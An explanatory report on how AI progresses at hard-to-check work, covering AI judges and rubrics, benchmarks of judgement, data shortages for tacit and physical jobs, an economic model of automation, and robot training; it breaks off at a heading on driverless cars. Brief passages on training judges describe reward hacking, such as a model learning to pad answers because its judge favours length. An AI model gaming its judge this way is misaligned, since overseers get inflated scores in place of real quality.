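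A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. It usually gives each answer a single score. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(b−a)), so a lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance. Once trained, the reward model can score millions of new answers without further human input. For creative writing, *Writing-Zero* instead uses a model that compares two pieces directly and writes a critique of them.

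Such judges have the same limits as the people who supplied the ratings. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which tries to train a judge to recognise expert writing, points out that non-experts' preferences can't establish that writing is of expert quality, let alone better. It also warns that training too hard against an imperfect judge leads to reward hacking. A common example is padding, which a model learns if the judge favours longer answers.

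*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tested how much expert ratings help in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, where people often have to rely on argument instead of proof. The researchers asked Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, to rate critiques, which are short arguments against a stated position. In one test set, it gave scores of at least 0.9 out of 1 to 29% of the model-written critiques that an expert had considered almost worthless. It gave scores that high to only 10% of equally poor critiques written by people.

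After training on a few hundred expert-rated critiques, the model gave none of these bad critiques such a high score. Across five divisions of the data, training closed about half the gap between the model and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge. In a follow-up on one of the five, longer training cut the model's error in ranking critiques from 0.11 to 0.05. The improvement also held on reworded critiques, so the model had not simply memorised phrases.

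This is good evidence that a small amount of expert work can produce a much better judge, but not yet that a model trained to score well with the judge would argue better. The researchers suggest training such a model as the next step and expect reward hacking to be a major challenge. Like the third judge's performance on ten attempts in the earlier table, a judge's accuracy on existing critiques doesn't show what will happen when a model starts searching for the judge's weaknesses.

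### Does training on checkable work improve other work?

If training on mathematics and code also taught models good judgement, it would hardly matter that other kinds of work lack checkers. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) examined this by separately varying the tasks a model practised on and the source of its scores.

Improvement in mathematics and code barely depended on the practice tasks or on whether the scores came from a reward model or a checker. A model that practised on ordinary chat requests, scored by a reward model, improved at mathematics nearly as much as one that practised on mathematics problems, scored by a checker. Practising on mathematics helped much less with chat requests. Open-ended answers kept improving only when the scores came from a reward model, and they improved more when the practice requests were more open-ended. When the scores came from a checker, improvement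 on open-ended work levelled off, whatever the practice tasks were.

So training on more mathematics alone may not produce good judgement, but developers may be able to train judgement directly and improve mathematical ability as well. However, the experiment was small. Each training run took 20 to 27 hours on the equivalent of one chip, and the models answered immediately, without reasoning at length or carrying out long assignments. Skills such as planning and noticing one's own mistakes might carry over better from long reasoning than from these short exercises. AI judges also scored the open-ended answers, so some of the improvement may have come from learning what those judges reward, although the pattern held when the researchers used different judges.

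### Can AI learn from results that arrive years later?

Benjamin Todd, who writes about careers and AI, argues that verifiability is a matter of degree. In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026), he says the standard training methods still work, but more slowly, on tasks that are hard to verify.

The length of the delay depends on how many separate results arrive, as well as how late they are. An AI that decides how much stock 10,000 shops should order gets 10,000 results, even if each takes a year. It could learn enough from them within a few years, provided the shops' results don't all depend on the same recession. Pension reform produces perhaps one result per country per generation, so collecting enough results to learn from would take centuries.

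Developers can avoid some of the wait by using old decisions with known results. They could give a model the information investors had about a company in 2020, have it choose whether to buy the shares, and score the choice using the 2025 price. But the model's pretraining data may have included the company's later success, in which case the model would be recalling the result instead of predicting it. For management and policy, the records also show only what followed the option someone chose. If a company closed a factory, they don't show how the company would have done if it had kept the factory open.

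The experiments with rubrics, judges and transfer all scored the attempts immediately. They are evidence that AI can learn from opinions about work, but not that it can learn from the work's eventual consequences. The difference hardly matters when expert opinion is a good guide to those consequences, but in fields where experts are often wrong, such as long-range investment, a model trained on their opinions would learn their mistakes too.

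### Is AI catching up in judgement?

The best measured trend comes from Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. Their index combines three tests:

- Agreement with experts about the quality of 1,461 arguments against various positions counts for 60%.
- Consistency counts for 20%. For example, a model shouldn't think it more likely that A and B are both true than that A is true.
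- Multiple-choice questions in decision theory, the study of rational choice, count for the remaining 20%.

Experts don't fully agree, so Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal model would score about 85 out of 100 on the first test. That makes the highest realistic score on the whole index about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off.

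The first test is the most relevant to judgement. According to Epoch AI, its score is the correlation between the model's ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. A judge at the ceiling of 85 would have a correlation of 0.85 and, in the example with 100 attempts, would choose one about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, much closer to the perfect judge's 2.5 than to 1.25. This assumes that the experts' ratings capture true quality, which is doubtful because one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments. A model that gave an argument a lower rating because of a flaw she had missed would lose marks.

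Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that scores on this test will start to level off near the ceiling in about August 2027. Todd extrapolates a longer trend and expects models to match the experts in the first half of 2028. He thinks many people confuse being worse at something with failing to improve at it, and he offers evidence from several other fields:

- On a set of realistic legal assignments from Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026. GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November.
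- In a test of research taste, models design experiments to improve an outcome with as little computing as possible. Their progress sped up around the start of 2026.
- In a New York Times quiz, readers preferred AI-written text to that of famous authors such as Ursula Le Guin more than half the time.

These examples make a complete halt in hard-to-check work very unlikely, but most of them involve the tasks in that group that are easier to check. A computer can score the research-taste test because its outcome is measurable, but there is no similar measure for a scientist's choice of a field to work in for ten years. The quiz shows only what readers liked on one reading. In law, 16% is a large improvement on zero, but the model still failed at about five assignments out of six. Todd himself accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly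 than AI's other abilities.

AI is therefore catching up with people in the kinds of judgement that researchers have measured. Its judgement is probably not catching up with its programming ability, though, and may be falling further behind. That spring, Greenblatt's impression was that judgement was improving more slowly than programming, and METR's November results also suggest this. In the year or so that models took to reach the "borderline" level at designing tests, the software tasks they could complete grew about tenfold in length. The comparison is tentative because there is no common scale for the two improvements.

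AI overtook the best mathematicians at finding proofs in 2026 and, on present trends, will match experts at rating short philosophical arguments one or two years later, in 2027 or 2028. Nobody can calculate a similar delay for choosing a research programme or running a company, because there is no good test of those abilities. The available tests probably make the delay look shorter than it is, because developers can train AI on the kinds of judgement that researchers can easily score.

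## Do some jobs leave too little data for AI to learn from?

AI may improve slowly at some jobs because they leave so few examples to learn from. Programmers save their work in files that show every change, and a journalist's work is itself a text. But a nurse who calms a frightened patient leaves perhaps one line in the chart, and a sales manager who persuades a client over lunch to stay with the company may leave only the receipt. The shortage of examples may slow AI's progress even when success is easy to check, as it is when a patient calms down.

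### Knowledge that people can't put into words

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face among a thousand, for instance, without being able to say how. In 2014 the economist David Autor named the problem that such tacit knowledge creates for automation "Polanyi's paradox". Traditional software follows rules that a programmer has written down, so computers took over payroll calculations long before they could write a persuasive paragraph.

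Machine learning gets around the paradox by using examples instead of rules. Nobody has written down the full rules of persuasion, but language models learned to persuade from examples of persuasive writing. Tacit knowledge is therefore an obstacle mainly where it leaves too few examples to learn from. For example, a negotiator may sense that the other side is bluffing and stay silent for ten seconds until the offer improves, but the signed contract will show the price and not the silence or the reason for it.

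Data can be missing for several reasons, and the remedies differ:

- **Nobody made a record.** World Economic Forum's *Why AI is replacing some jobs faster than others*, an opinion article, contrasts construction, which barely keeps digital records, with software, where the website GitHub hosts at least 28 million public collections of code.
- **Outsiders can't use the records.** The same article notes that hospitals, insurers and clinics each hold parts of a patient's history, and that less than 10% of surgical datasets are publicly accessible. American privacy law also restricts the use of students' data.
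- **The records apply to only one employer.** An experienced employee knows which client prefers a phone call and which manager really approves spending. A complete record of one firm's habits would be of limited use at the next firm.

A new law or a payment could open the hospital's files overnight. Neither would produce a record of a conversation that nobody wrote down.

### Which kinds of work do developers test?

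When models were much weaker than they are now, Second Thoughts' *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* argued that people were forecasting AI that could do everything humans do, although nobody in the field had described what humans do. A support specialist, for example, has to decide when to ask for help, whom to ask and how to take up as little of that person's time as possible.

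*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares the tests that developers use with the work Americans do in 1,016 occupations. The team collected 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks. A language model then matched a sample of the tasks to O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations and work activities. Two people checked 90 of the matches, with about 90% agreement.

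The tests cluster in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of American workers. Very few tests cover some other fields, even though people in those fields do most of their work on computers.

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The pattern is similar for skills. Most tests focus on getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each skill is weighted by its importance in each job. Interacting with other people matters in most occupations, but the tests hardly cover it. Agents also did worse at coordinating with others than at self-contained work, even on fairly simple tasks.

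A second count had a similar result. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) sorted 452 public benchmarks by O\*NET's 41 general work activities and found none for 17 of them, all physical or managerial. Even the activities with benchmarks may be poorly tested. "Developing objectives and strategies" has two benchmarks, one of which is the American bar exam.

These studies measure what developers test, which is only indirect evidence of what data exist. Managers produce huge numbers of emails, plans and spreadsheets, so a shortage of management tests doesn't prove a shortage of management data. Wang and colleagues think developers have favoured tasks that are convenient to specify and check. If they're right, developers could close part of the gap by working on other fields. Developers may also have private tests and training data that neither study could count.

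### A model in which work creates its own data

Three economists at MIT have worked out what would happen if data came from doing the work. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy made up of many tasks, each of which people or capital can perform. Capital here means computers, robots and the AI that runs on them. Every unit of a task that anyone completes adds a unit of data about that task, and the data never disappear. One unit of capital produces

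f × D^η

units of a task, where D is the amount of data about it and f is how useful those data are. The exponent η (eta), between 0 and 1, measures how quickly the benefit of more data diminishes. At η = 0.2, ten times as much data makes AI only 1.6 times as productive.

Firms automate a task when capital becomes cheaper than labour for that task, which can be long after AI is first able to do it. Suppose a worker costs $40 an hour and settles eight insurance claims an hour, which works out to $5 a claim. An AI that costs $10 an hour and settles one claim an hour costs $10 a claim, which is too expensive. The firm would switch if the AI could settle more than two claims an hour. With η at 0.2 and prices unchanged, going from one claim an hour to two takes 32 times as much data.

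The result also depends on σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If one task becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, buyers use about σ% less of it relative to the other. A hospital can't make up for a lack of nursing by doing more billing, so σ between nursing and billing is well below 1. A company that can advertise by email or by post may switch almost entirely to whichever is cheaper, so σ between the two is high.

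Now suppose AI already performs two tasks and has ten times as much data about the first. With η at 0.2, AI is 1.6 times as productive at the first task, which makes that task cheaper. If σ is 0.5, the economy produces only about 1.3 times as much of the first task as of the second. New data arrive in that same ratio, so the existing 10-to-1 gap shrinks. If σ is 5.5, the economy produces 12.6 times as much of the first task, and the gap widens. The turning point is σ = 5, which is 1/η.

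Farboodi and colleagues prove that when AI can learn each task only from that task's own data, how far automation goes depends on the same threshold. If σ ≤ 1/η, no task falls ever further behind, AI eventually becomes cheaper than people at each one, and people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero. People doing the data-poor tasks produce the data that AI later uses to replace them, and in the long run their wages stop growing. If σ > 1/η and tasks differ enough in how useful their data are, capital concentrates on the data-rich tasks, so automation stays partial and wages keep growing.

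### How slow is the last stretch?

Even when automation is eventually completed, the last part can take an extremely long time. With a fixed stock of capital and σ below 1/η, people's share of tasks eventually shrinks in proportion to t^(−η/(1−η)), where t is time. This is a power law, so each further halving takes longer than the one before. The table shows how the results depend on η. The middle rows use the two estimates of β from the Chinchilla scaling law, on the simple assumption that AI's productivity is the reciprocal of the error that more data can remove.

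| η | Productivity gain from ten times the data | Automation can stay partial if σ is above | Time needed to halve people's share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.6-fold | 5.0 | 16 times as long as so far |
| 0.28 | 1.9-fold | 3.6 | 5.9 times |
| 0.37 | 2.3-fold | 2.7 | 3.3 times |
| 0.50 | 3.2-fold | 2.0 | 2 times |

In the top row, if people still did 10% of tasks in year 20, they would still do 5% in year 320. But automation may slow down only after most of the work has been automated. In one simulation by Farboodi and colleagues, automation rises quickly to about 95% of tasks before it slows. They find that people keep doing some tasks for a long time because they remain cheaper than AI, given the price of computing, not because AI can't do those tasks.

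The centuries-long timeline in the example above depends on a fixed stock of capital, meaning that the economy never builds another data centre. When Farboodi and colleagues instead let people save and invest in more machines, and treat all tasks alike, automation is complete within a finite time and output grows without limit. This is not a forecast, because no real economy could produce unlimited output.

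### Can data about one job help with another?

So far we have assumed that AI learns each task only from that task's own data. Farboodi and colleagues also study spillovers, in which data about one task make AI better at others. Records of programming might help with spreadsheets, spreadsheets with accounting, and accounting with running a business. If chains like this connect every task to every other, with a limited number of links and none too weak, automation becomes complete in the long run whatever the values of σ and η. A task with little data of its own can't keep falling further behind, because some fraction of what AI learns from other tasks always carries over to it.

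Automation can still be slow even with these chains. Suppose data moves freely between software tasks but little of it reaches the rest of the economy. Better links among software tasks can then delay automation elsewhere, because they make computing power more valuable in software and give firms less reason to use it for anything else.

This result assumes that enough related data can make up for having none of the right kind. Data from one accounting program may make up for missing data from another, but it's much less obvious that a model could learn when to stay silent in a negotiation from any number of spreadsheets. In an extension, Farboodi and colleagues consider a task that needs several kinds of data together, and in the extreme case the scarcest kind limits performance.

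### What the model takes for granted

The model assumes that every task leaves some useful data, so it can't show whether tacit work leaves enough. The usefulness of a task's data, f, may be low but is never zero. If f were zero for negotiation, no amount of human negotiating would make AI better at it. Farboodi and colleagues accept that AI can't yet do some tasks at all. They suspect this is a "cold start" problem that paid experts and better workplace recording will eventually solve.

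Several other assumptions in the model favour automation. Firms share all their data for free, whereas real law firms guard their files. Data never go out of date, though in reality clients leave and companies reorganise. AI's productivity can rise without limit as data accumulate. The baseline set of tasks is fixed, but Farboodi and colleagues note that people would have at least a temporary advantage at new tasks, which nobody has data on yet.

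However, the basic model leaves out improvements in algorithms. If new methods let AI learn more from each example, tasks with little data could become cheap to automate even if nobody recorded more examples of them.

Farboodi and colleagues chose 0.2 for η to illustrate their results and did not estimate it. To estimate η for an occupation, researchers could train the same model on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 records of its work and measure how the cost of an acceptable result falls. To measure spillovers, they could leave out all data from one occupation and see how much worse the model becomes at it. To estimate σ, they would need to see how much customers change what they buy when AI makes one service much cheaper.

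If η is around 0.2 to 0.4, automation stays partial only when tasks substitute for one another very easily. That seems unlikely for the economy as a whole, where a company can't replace management with more bookkeeping. Lack of data could more plausibly protect a job if the work leaves almost nothing that AI can use, a case the model excludes.

### Recording people at their screens

Companies are now trying to collect more data on how people do their jobs. In April 2026, BusinessWorld reported from memos seen by Reuters that Meta had told its US employees it would install software to record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, along with occasional pictures of their screens. Meta wanted to use the recordings to train AI agents to do work tasks by themselves. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports that more than 1,500 people signed a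 petition against the programme, and that Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. By 23 June, Meta was investigating security concerns about the programme and planned to pause it for an unknown period, according to *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

Few recordings of people working on computers are openly available. *CUA-Suite* (2026) offers about 55 hours of video in which experts carry out roughly 10,000 tasks in 87 computer programs. The largest earlier open collection had the equivalent of less than 20 hours. The tasks in *CUA-Suite* average only about 20 seconds each, so the videos show how to use a program more than how to do a job.

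Private collections can be far larger. The start-up Standard Intelligence has 11 million hours of screen recordings, equivalent to more than 5,000 years of full-time work, and trained a model called FDM-1 on part of them. Most videos don't show which keys and buttons the person pressed, so the company trained another model to work these out and used it to label the recordings, as it describes in *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*. FDM-1 can explore complicated websites and carry out sequences of steps in engineering-design software. In *A Brief Fundraising Update*, the company says that computing power has replaced data as the limit on its progress on computer use. A company raising money has reason to say so, but its collection is 200,000 times the size of the open one, which makes the claim believable for clicking and typing.

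Even 11 million hours of screen recordings may contain little of the knowledge Polanyi described. For example, a recording might show a manager deleting a paragraph from an email to a client, but not that the client had sounded irritated on the phone that morning.

### Buying examples and building pretend offices

Developers also pay people to supply data that ordinary records leave out. OpenAI's Project Stagecraft has employed about 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers, in fields from farming to commercial flying, to write tasks that reflect real work, according to beSpacific's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT on everything from farming*, which reproduces a Business Insider report. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* reports that OpenAI has asked contractors for actual files from their past and current jobs. Contractors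 send the original request along with the finished work, so that a model can learn from both. OpenAI gives them a tool for removing confidential information.

Other records come from failed start-ups, which Gizmodo reports are selling their old emails and workplace chats on Slack for as much as hundreds of thousands of dollars. These conversations contain the false starts and misunderstandings that finished documents leave out, but they may be a poor guide to good management, since the businesses failed.

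AI companies use such material to build simulated workplaces, where a model can practise and be scored. One supplier, micro1, sells a mock holding company, according to Futurism's *Whale Fall*. Barber and Denain asked 18 people at AI laboratories and their start-up suppliers about this work for Epoch AI. They report that a single practice task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and that a good copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. According to SemiAnalysis, simple copies of websites cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds.

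The best documented result comes from *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), which simulates the customer-support department of a computer-parts seller, with more than 2,500 customers, orders, products and other records. Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, a large Chinese model, on 1,000 tasks, using scoring rubrics written by experts. Its success rate on tasks it had not seen rose from 25% to 37%, so it still failed almost two-thirds of them. It also improved by 4.5 to 7.4 percentage points on three outside tests of using software tools and serving customers, which suggests that some of what it learned applies beyond the simulated company. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells such training environments.

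Some of the mistakes leading models made in the same simulation involved knowledge that an employee would pick up quickly. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to find all of November's orders for a product, the search tool returned ten, the most it could show at once. The model treated the list as complete, although it went back only to 18 November. Experts can turn this kind of unwritten workplace knowledge into training data by writing a rubric that penalises the mistake.

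AI can also generate the offices that models practice in. *AgentMercury* (2026) used business environments written by AI to train small models, whose scores then rose by 0.2 to 5.9 points across eight kinds of unfamiliar office work, or about three points on average. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a language model simulates the computer system by predicting what would happen after each action. Practice in 4,000 of these simulated settings raised scores on two tests of agents by 4.3 and 7.1 points. But the benefit shrank when the simulator started without a detailed enough description of the situation, so somebody still has to know what the office is like.

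### Is the shortage permanent?

For most work on a computer, developers could probably overcome the shortage of data by spending an amount that is fairly small by the AI industry's standards. Suppose a developer bought 1,000 practice tasks, as many as Mehta and colleagues used, for each of the 1,016 US occupations. At the prices Barber and Denain found, the tasks would cost between $200 million and $2 billion. Training on them would cost about $2.4 billion more, at an estimated $2,400 of computing per task. By comparison, Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on practice environments in a year, and Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

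A thousand tasks would not be enough to automate an occupation, and many occupations are largely physical, which raises separate problems with robot data. Spending more money also doesn't guarantee good tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees found experts easily enough but had trouble managing them, checking their work and making sure they weren't using AI to write the tasks. Still, companies usually get better at solving ordinary business problems like these with practice.

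There is much less evidence about work that happens between people. The experiments above mostly measured gains in using software, and none tested whether recordings of real negotiations or client meetings make a model better at handling them. Many such conversations already take place on video calls, which are easy to record, so the main obstacle there is getting permission from employees, clients and patients. Meta's experience suggests that permission can be hard to get even inside a company that is building AI, although some employers will insist on recording.

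Recording helps least with events that are rare or specific to one place. A company may negotiate only one merger in a decade, and a new chief executive may change how the company works before anyone has collected enough examples of the old way. Examples of work at the very top of a profession are also scarce, though in mathematics a model made good use of a trick that only a handful of people had tried.

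People also learn these things from little data. A junior negotiator may become competent after sitting in on fifty meetings, so fifty meetings contain enough information for a good learner. A model that learned as much from each example as a person does could do the same if it were allowed to attend. Until then, lack of data best protects jobs that depend on private conversations and long acquaintance with particular people, such as a family solicitor's or a senior manager's, while the routine office work around them becomes steadily cheaper to record and automate.

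## Could physical work stay out of reach?

Unlike a family solicitor, who works mostly with words, a plumber leaves little record of the work apart from the repaired pipe. Even an AI that knew everything about plumbing would need hands to do it. If robots never became good enough with their hands, AI might transform the economy through computer work alone, but people would keep every job that needs hands.

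### How many jobs are physical?

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements Survey* found that in 2025, 30.3% of American workers had sedentary jobs, 33.7% had jobs that require light strength, and 36% had jobs that require more. Workers in sedentary jobs sit for at least two-thirds of the day and never lift more than 10 pounds, according to the Bureau's *Occupational Requirements in the United States* (2024). Light work can mean lifting up to 25 pounds.

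If AI could do every sedentary job but no others, 70% of jobs would still need people. If it could also do the light jobs, only 36% would. So a limit on robots would keep AI from doing most jobs only if it applied to much of the light group, which includes 85% of waiters, 76% of dental assistants and 64% of cashiers. Few of these people could do their work through a screen, although shops need fewer cashiers when customers scan their own groceries.

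Physical jobs account for a smaller share of wages than of jobs, because many pay badly. The average American wage was $69,770 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Construction workers averaged $65,360 and fast-food workers $32,150. If the 36% of workers in the more strenuous jobs earned $45,000 on average, they would receive 23% of all wages. If they earned as much as construction workers, they would receive 34%. Including light jobs probably raises the share above half. For example, if sedentary workers averaged $95,230, as business and finance staff do, everyone else would receive 59% of wages.

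### Why do robots struggle with what toddlers can do?

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests, but very hard, and perhaps impossible, to make them perceive and move as well as a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox, and people often treat it as a forecast. For instance, United Nations University's *AI is Not a High-Precision Technology, and This Has Profound Implications* concludes that caregiving, construction and hospitality are far harder to automate than data processing.

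Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been perceiving and moving for up to a billion years, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. He thought reasoning isn't especially difficult, and that people find it hard only because they haven't had time to evolve to be good at it.

One problem with this explanation is that the human genome is too small to store a trained brain. It holds less than a gigabyte of information, while the brain has about 100 trillion connections. Epoch AI therefore compares evolution to designing a neural network and its training method, and a person's lifetime to training the network. It estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^23 to 10^25 operations by the age of 30. That is less than the 10^26 that developers can now use to train a single model, so a shortage of computing power probably doesn't explain why robots are clumsy.

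Other proposed causes are more specific. People constantly adjust their grip by touch, which cameras can't measure. A robot that is losing its balance has to react at once, so it can't think for ten minutes as a language model can before answering. Robots' mistakes also do more damage during practice. A model that writes a faulty program can try again a thousand times for a few dollars, but a robot may break crockery or injure patients.

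The paradox is only a pattern, and perhaps not a reliable one. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) argues that nobody has tested it and that it comes from the problems AI researchers choose to discuss. According to the essay, they ignore tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright an image is, and mostly avoid tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. That leaves mainly tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, so the paradox appears to hold. The essay also points out that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until about 2012, when AI became much better at recognising objects. Robotics could have a similar breakthrough. Progress on touch, reaction speed and avoiding damaging mistakes is a better guide to when that might happen than the paradox is, because engineers can work on each of these problems.

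### How do developers train robots?

The most direct method is teleoperation. A person repeatedly steers a robot by remote control through a task such as folding a towel, while a computer records the camera images and the position of every motor. A model then learns to predict the next movements from the images, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. The recordings contain exactly the data a robot needs, but each hour of data takes at least an hour of a skilled operator's time.

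Simulation is much cheaper, and it works well for walking and balance. In *Introducing Helix 02*, Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, describes how it trained one part of its control system entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 environments in parallel. The simulator varied conditions at random so that the real world would seem like one more variation.

Handling objects is harder to simulate. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, explains in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025) that grasping depends on tiny changes in friction, in the shape of soft materials and in where surfaces touch. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water, so a robot can succeed in a realistic-looking simulation and still fail with a real glass.

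Developers also use video of people at work. Ordinary video doesn't show how hard hands press, and exact three-dimensional movements are difficult to recover from it. Some datasets include part of this missing information. The chipmaker NVIDIA has a million hours of video from people's own viewpoint, with continuous tracking of their heads and hands, and released 100,000 of those hours in November 2026, according to *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026). For *RDT2*, researchers collected more than 10,000 hours of people demonstrating household tasks with a hand-held device.

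The models that learn from all this are called vision-language-action models, and they turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes π0.7, a model from the start-up Physical Intelligence that combines a Google language model of four billion parameters with a smaller network that generates the motions. Each training recording has labels for how fast and how well the robot did the task. When the robot is in use, the user asks for fast, high-quality work, so the model can learn from clumsy attempts without imitating them.

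In Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), researchers told a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which they had collected no demonstrations. With only that instruction, the robot made a few false starts and finished part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The researchers then used the spoken steps to train a second model to give the instructions, so the robot could work without a human coach. They later found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer in the training data, along with some from a public dataset, so the appliance was not completely new to the model.

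### Is there a 100,000-year data gap?

Goldberg estimated in 2025 that robots had about 100,000 years less training data than large AI models. That is how long a person would need to read or view all the text and images used to train one such model. Reading the 15 trillion tokens behind Llama 3 would take a similar time, about 86,000 years without a break, at three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute. The largest set of robot data at the time contained about one year of video and motor positions recorded together, which companies had collected in less than a year. At that rate, collecting as much data for robots would take about 100,000 years.

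But the rate has risen quickly. Yao Maoqing, who runs a Chinese company that supplies robot data, says developers mostly talked about 10,000 hours in early 2025. By the end of that year some had 200,000, and in 2026 customers asked for ten million, according to *机器人开始向更多人类买数据* (张, 2026). Figure pays people around the world to film themselves doing chores and other work. *Figure正式发布Index* (智东西, 2026) reports that the company's collection, Index, was growing by 30 minutes of video every second in August 2026. *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026) reports a rate of 55 minutes a second by late September, which amounts to 3,300 years of footage a year.

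| Data | Amount | Main shortcoming for training robots |
|---|---|---|
| Text and images behind a large model | 100,000 years | No movements to copy |
| Videos on YouTube | 35,000 years | No exact movements, force or touch |
| Figure's Index, at the September 2026 rate | 3,300 years per year | No motor commands, force or touch |
| NVIDIA's full collection of human movement | 114 years | No force or touch |
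| Package-sorting robots from Ambi Robotics | 22 years | Only packages |
| Largest teleoperated dataset in mid-2025 | 1 year | Small |

At Index's September rate, Figure would need about 30 years to reach 100,000 years of video, and less if the rate kept rising. That video wouldn't close Goldberg's gap, because he was counting data that include a robot's own movements. But if human video can replace much of the robot data, 100,000 years is a poor forecast of how long collecting enough data will take.

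The estimate also assumes that robots need as many hours of data as language models do. Nobody knows whether that's true. An hour of video contains far more information than an hour of reading, although much of that information is repetitive. People, at least, need far less data, since a twenty-year-old has had only twenty years of experience.

Data from one robot can also help another. Physical Intelligence used its π0.7 model to fold T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, though the company had collected folding data only on a much smaller robot. The model succeeded about as often as expert operators did when they first tried the task by remote control on the same arms. Those operators had an average of 375 hours of experience.

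Goldberg doesn't think the wait will be 100,000 years. He expects companies to combine learning with traditional engineering, put robots to work on narrow tasks and use the resulting data to teach them related ones. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected its 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. His company benefits if customers accept this argument, but The Robot Report describes a wider dispute among roboticists over whether to collect more data or rely on engineering.

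Collecting varied training data may prove harder than collecting a lot of it. A robot learns much less from picking up a cup 10,000 times in one room than from picking up a cup in 10,000 different kitchens. Yao says that the market is already oversupplied with recordings of people folding clothes, and that customers now need skills such as plumbing, car repair and hairdressing, which developers have to add one at a time.

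### What can robots do in 2026?

The best evidence on how robots perform in unfamiliar homes comes from Figure's September test of its Helix 2.5 model. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its humanoid robots tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels, without first collecting data there. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026).

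The scoring was strict, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. To pass the tidying test, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. But only the homes and objects were new, because the robots had already learned the three chores elsewhere. Some competitors say the model doesn't generalise at all, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026).

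Figure's most quoted comparison is with a model that had the same training in the chores but no pretraining on Index. That model succeeded only 9% of the time, but it started from random numbers, whereas Figure's previous system, Helix 02, started from a model already trained on images and text. Helix 2.5's sixfold gain is therefore good evidence that pretraining helps, but not that videos of chores work better than the usual starting point. The comparison with Helix 02 is more useful. Helix 2.5 did as well in homes it had never seen as Helix 02 did at a single site where it had been trained, with half as much data on the chores themselves.

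A success rate of 56% is still far too low for a cleaner. If the three chores were equally difficult and failures were independent, a robot would complete all three in 18% of homes. The robots were also slow at some of the work. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that in Figure's videos, one robot tidied a room in about a minute and a half but took more than five minutes to fold four towels, a rate of fewer than 50 an hour.

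Businesses can use less capable robots by giving them one task in one place and having people help when something goes wrong. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) describes two such trials. In a laundry, a robot running an earlier Physical Intelligence model worked without help 92% of the time. In a warehouse, another packed 165 items an hour. If each robot needs help 8% of the time, one remote worker could in principle look after twelve robots, though in practice the number would be lower because several would sometimes need help at once.

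Companies are starting to order robots in large numbers. Koetsier reports $300 million in orders for Digit 5, a robot made by the American company Agility. These advances make the OECD's digital-only scenario, in which robots get no better between 2025 and 2030, look unlikely. But cars are still the largest group of robots that work among the public without a person beside them.

### How long did driverless cars take?

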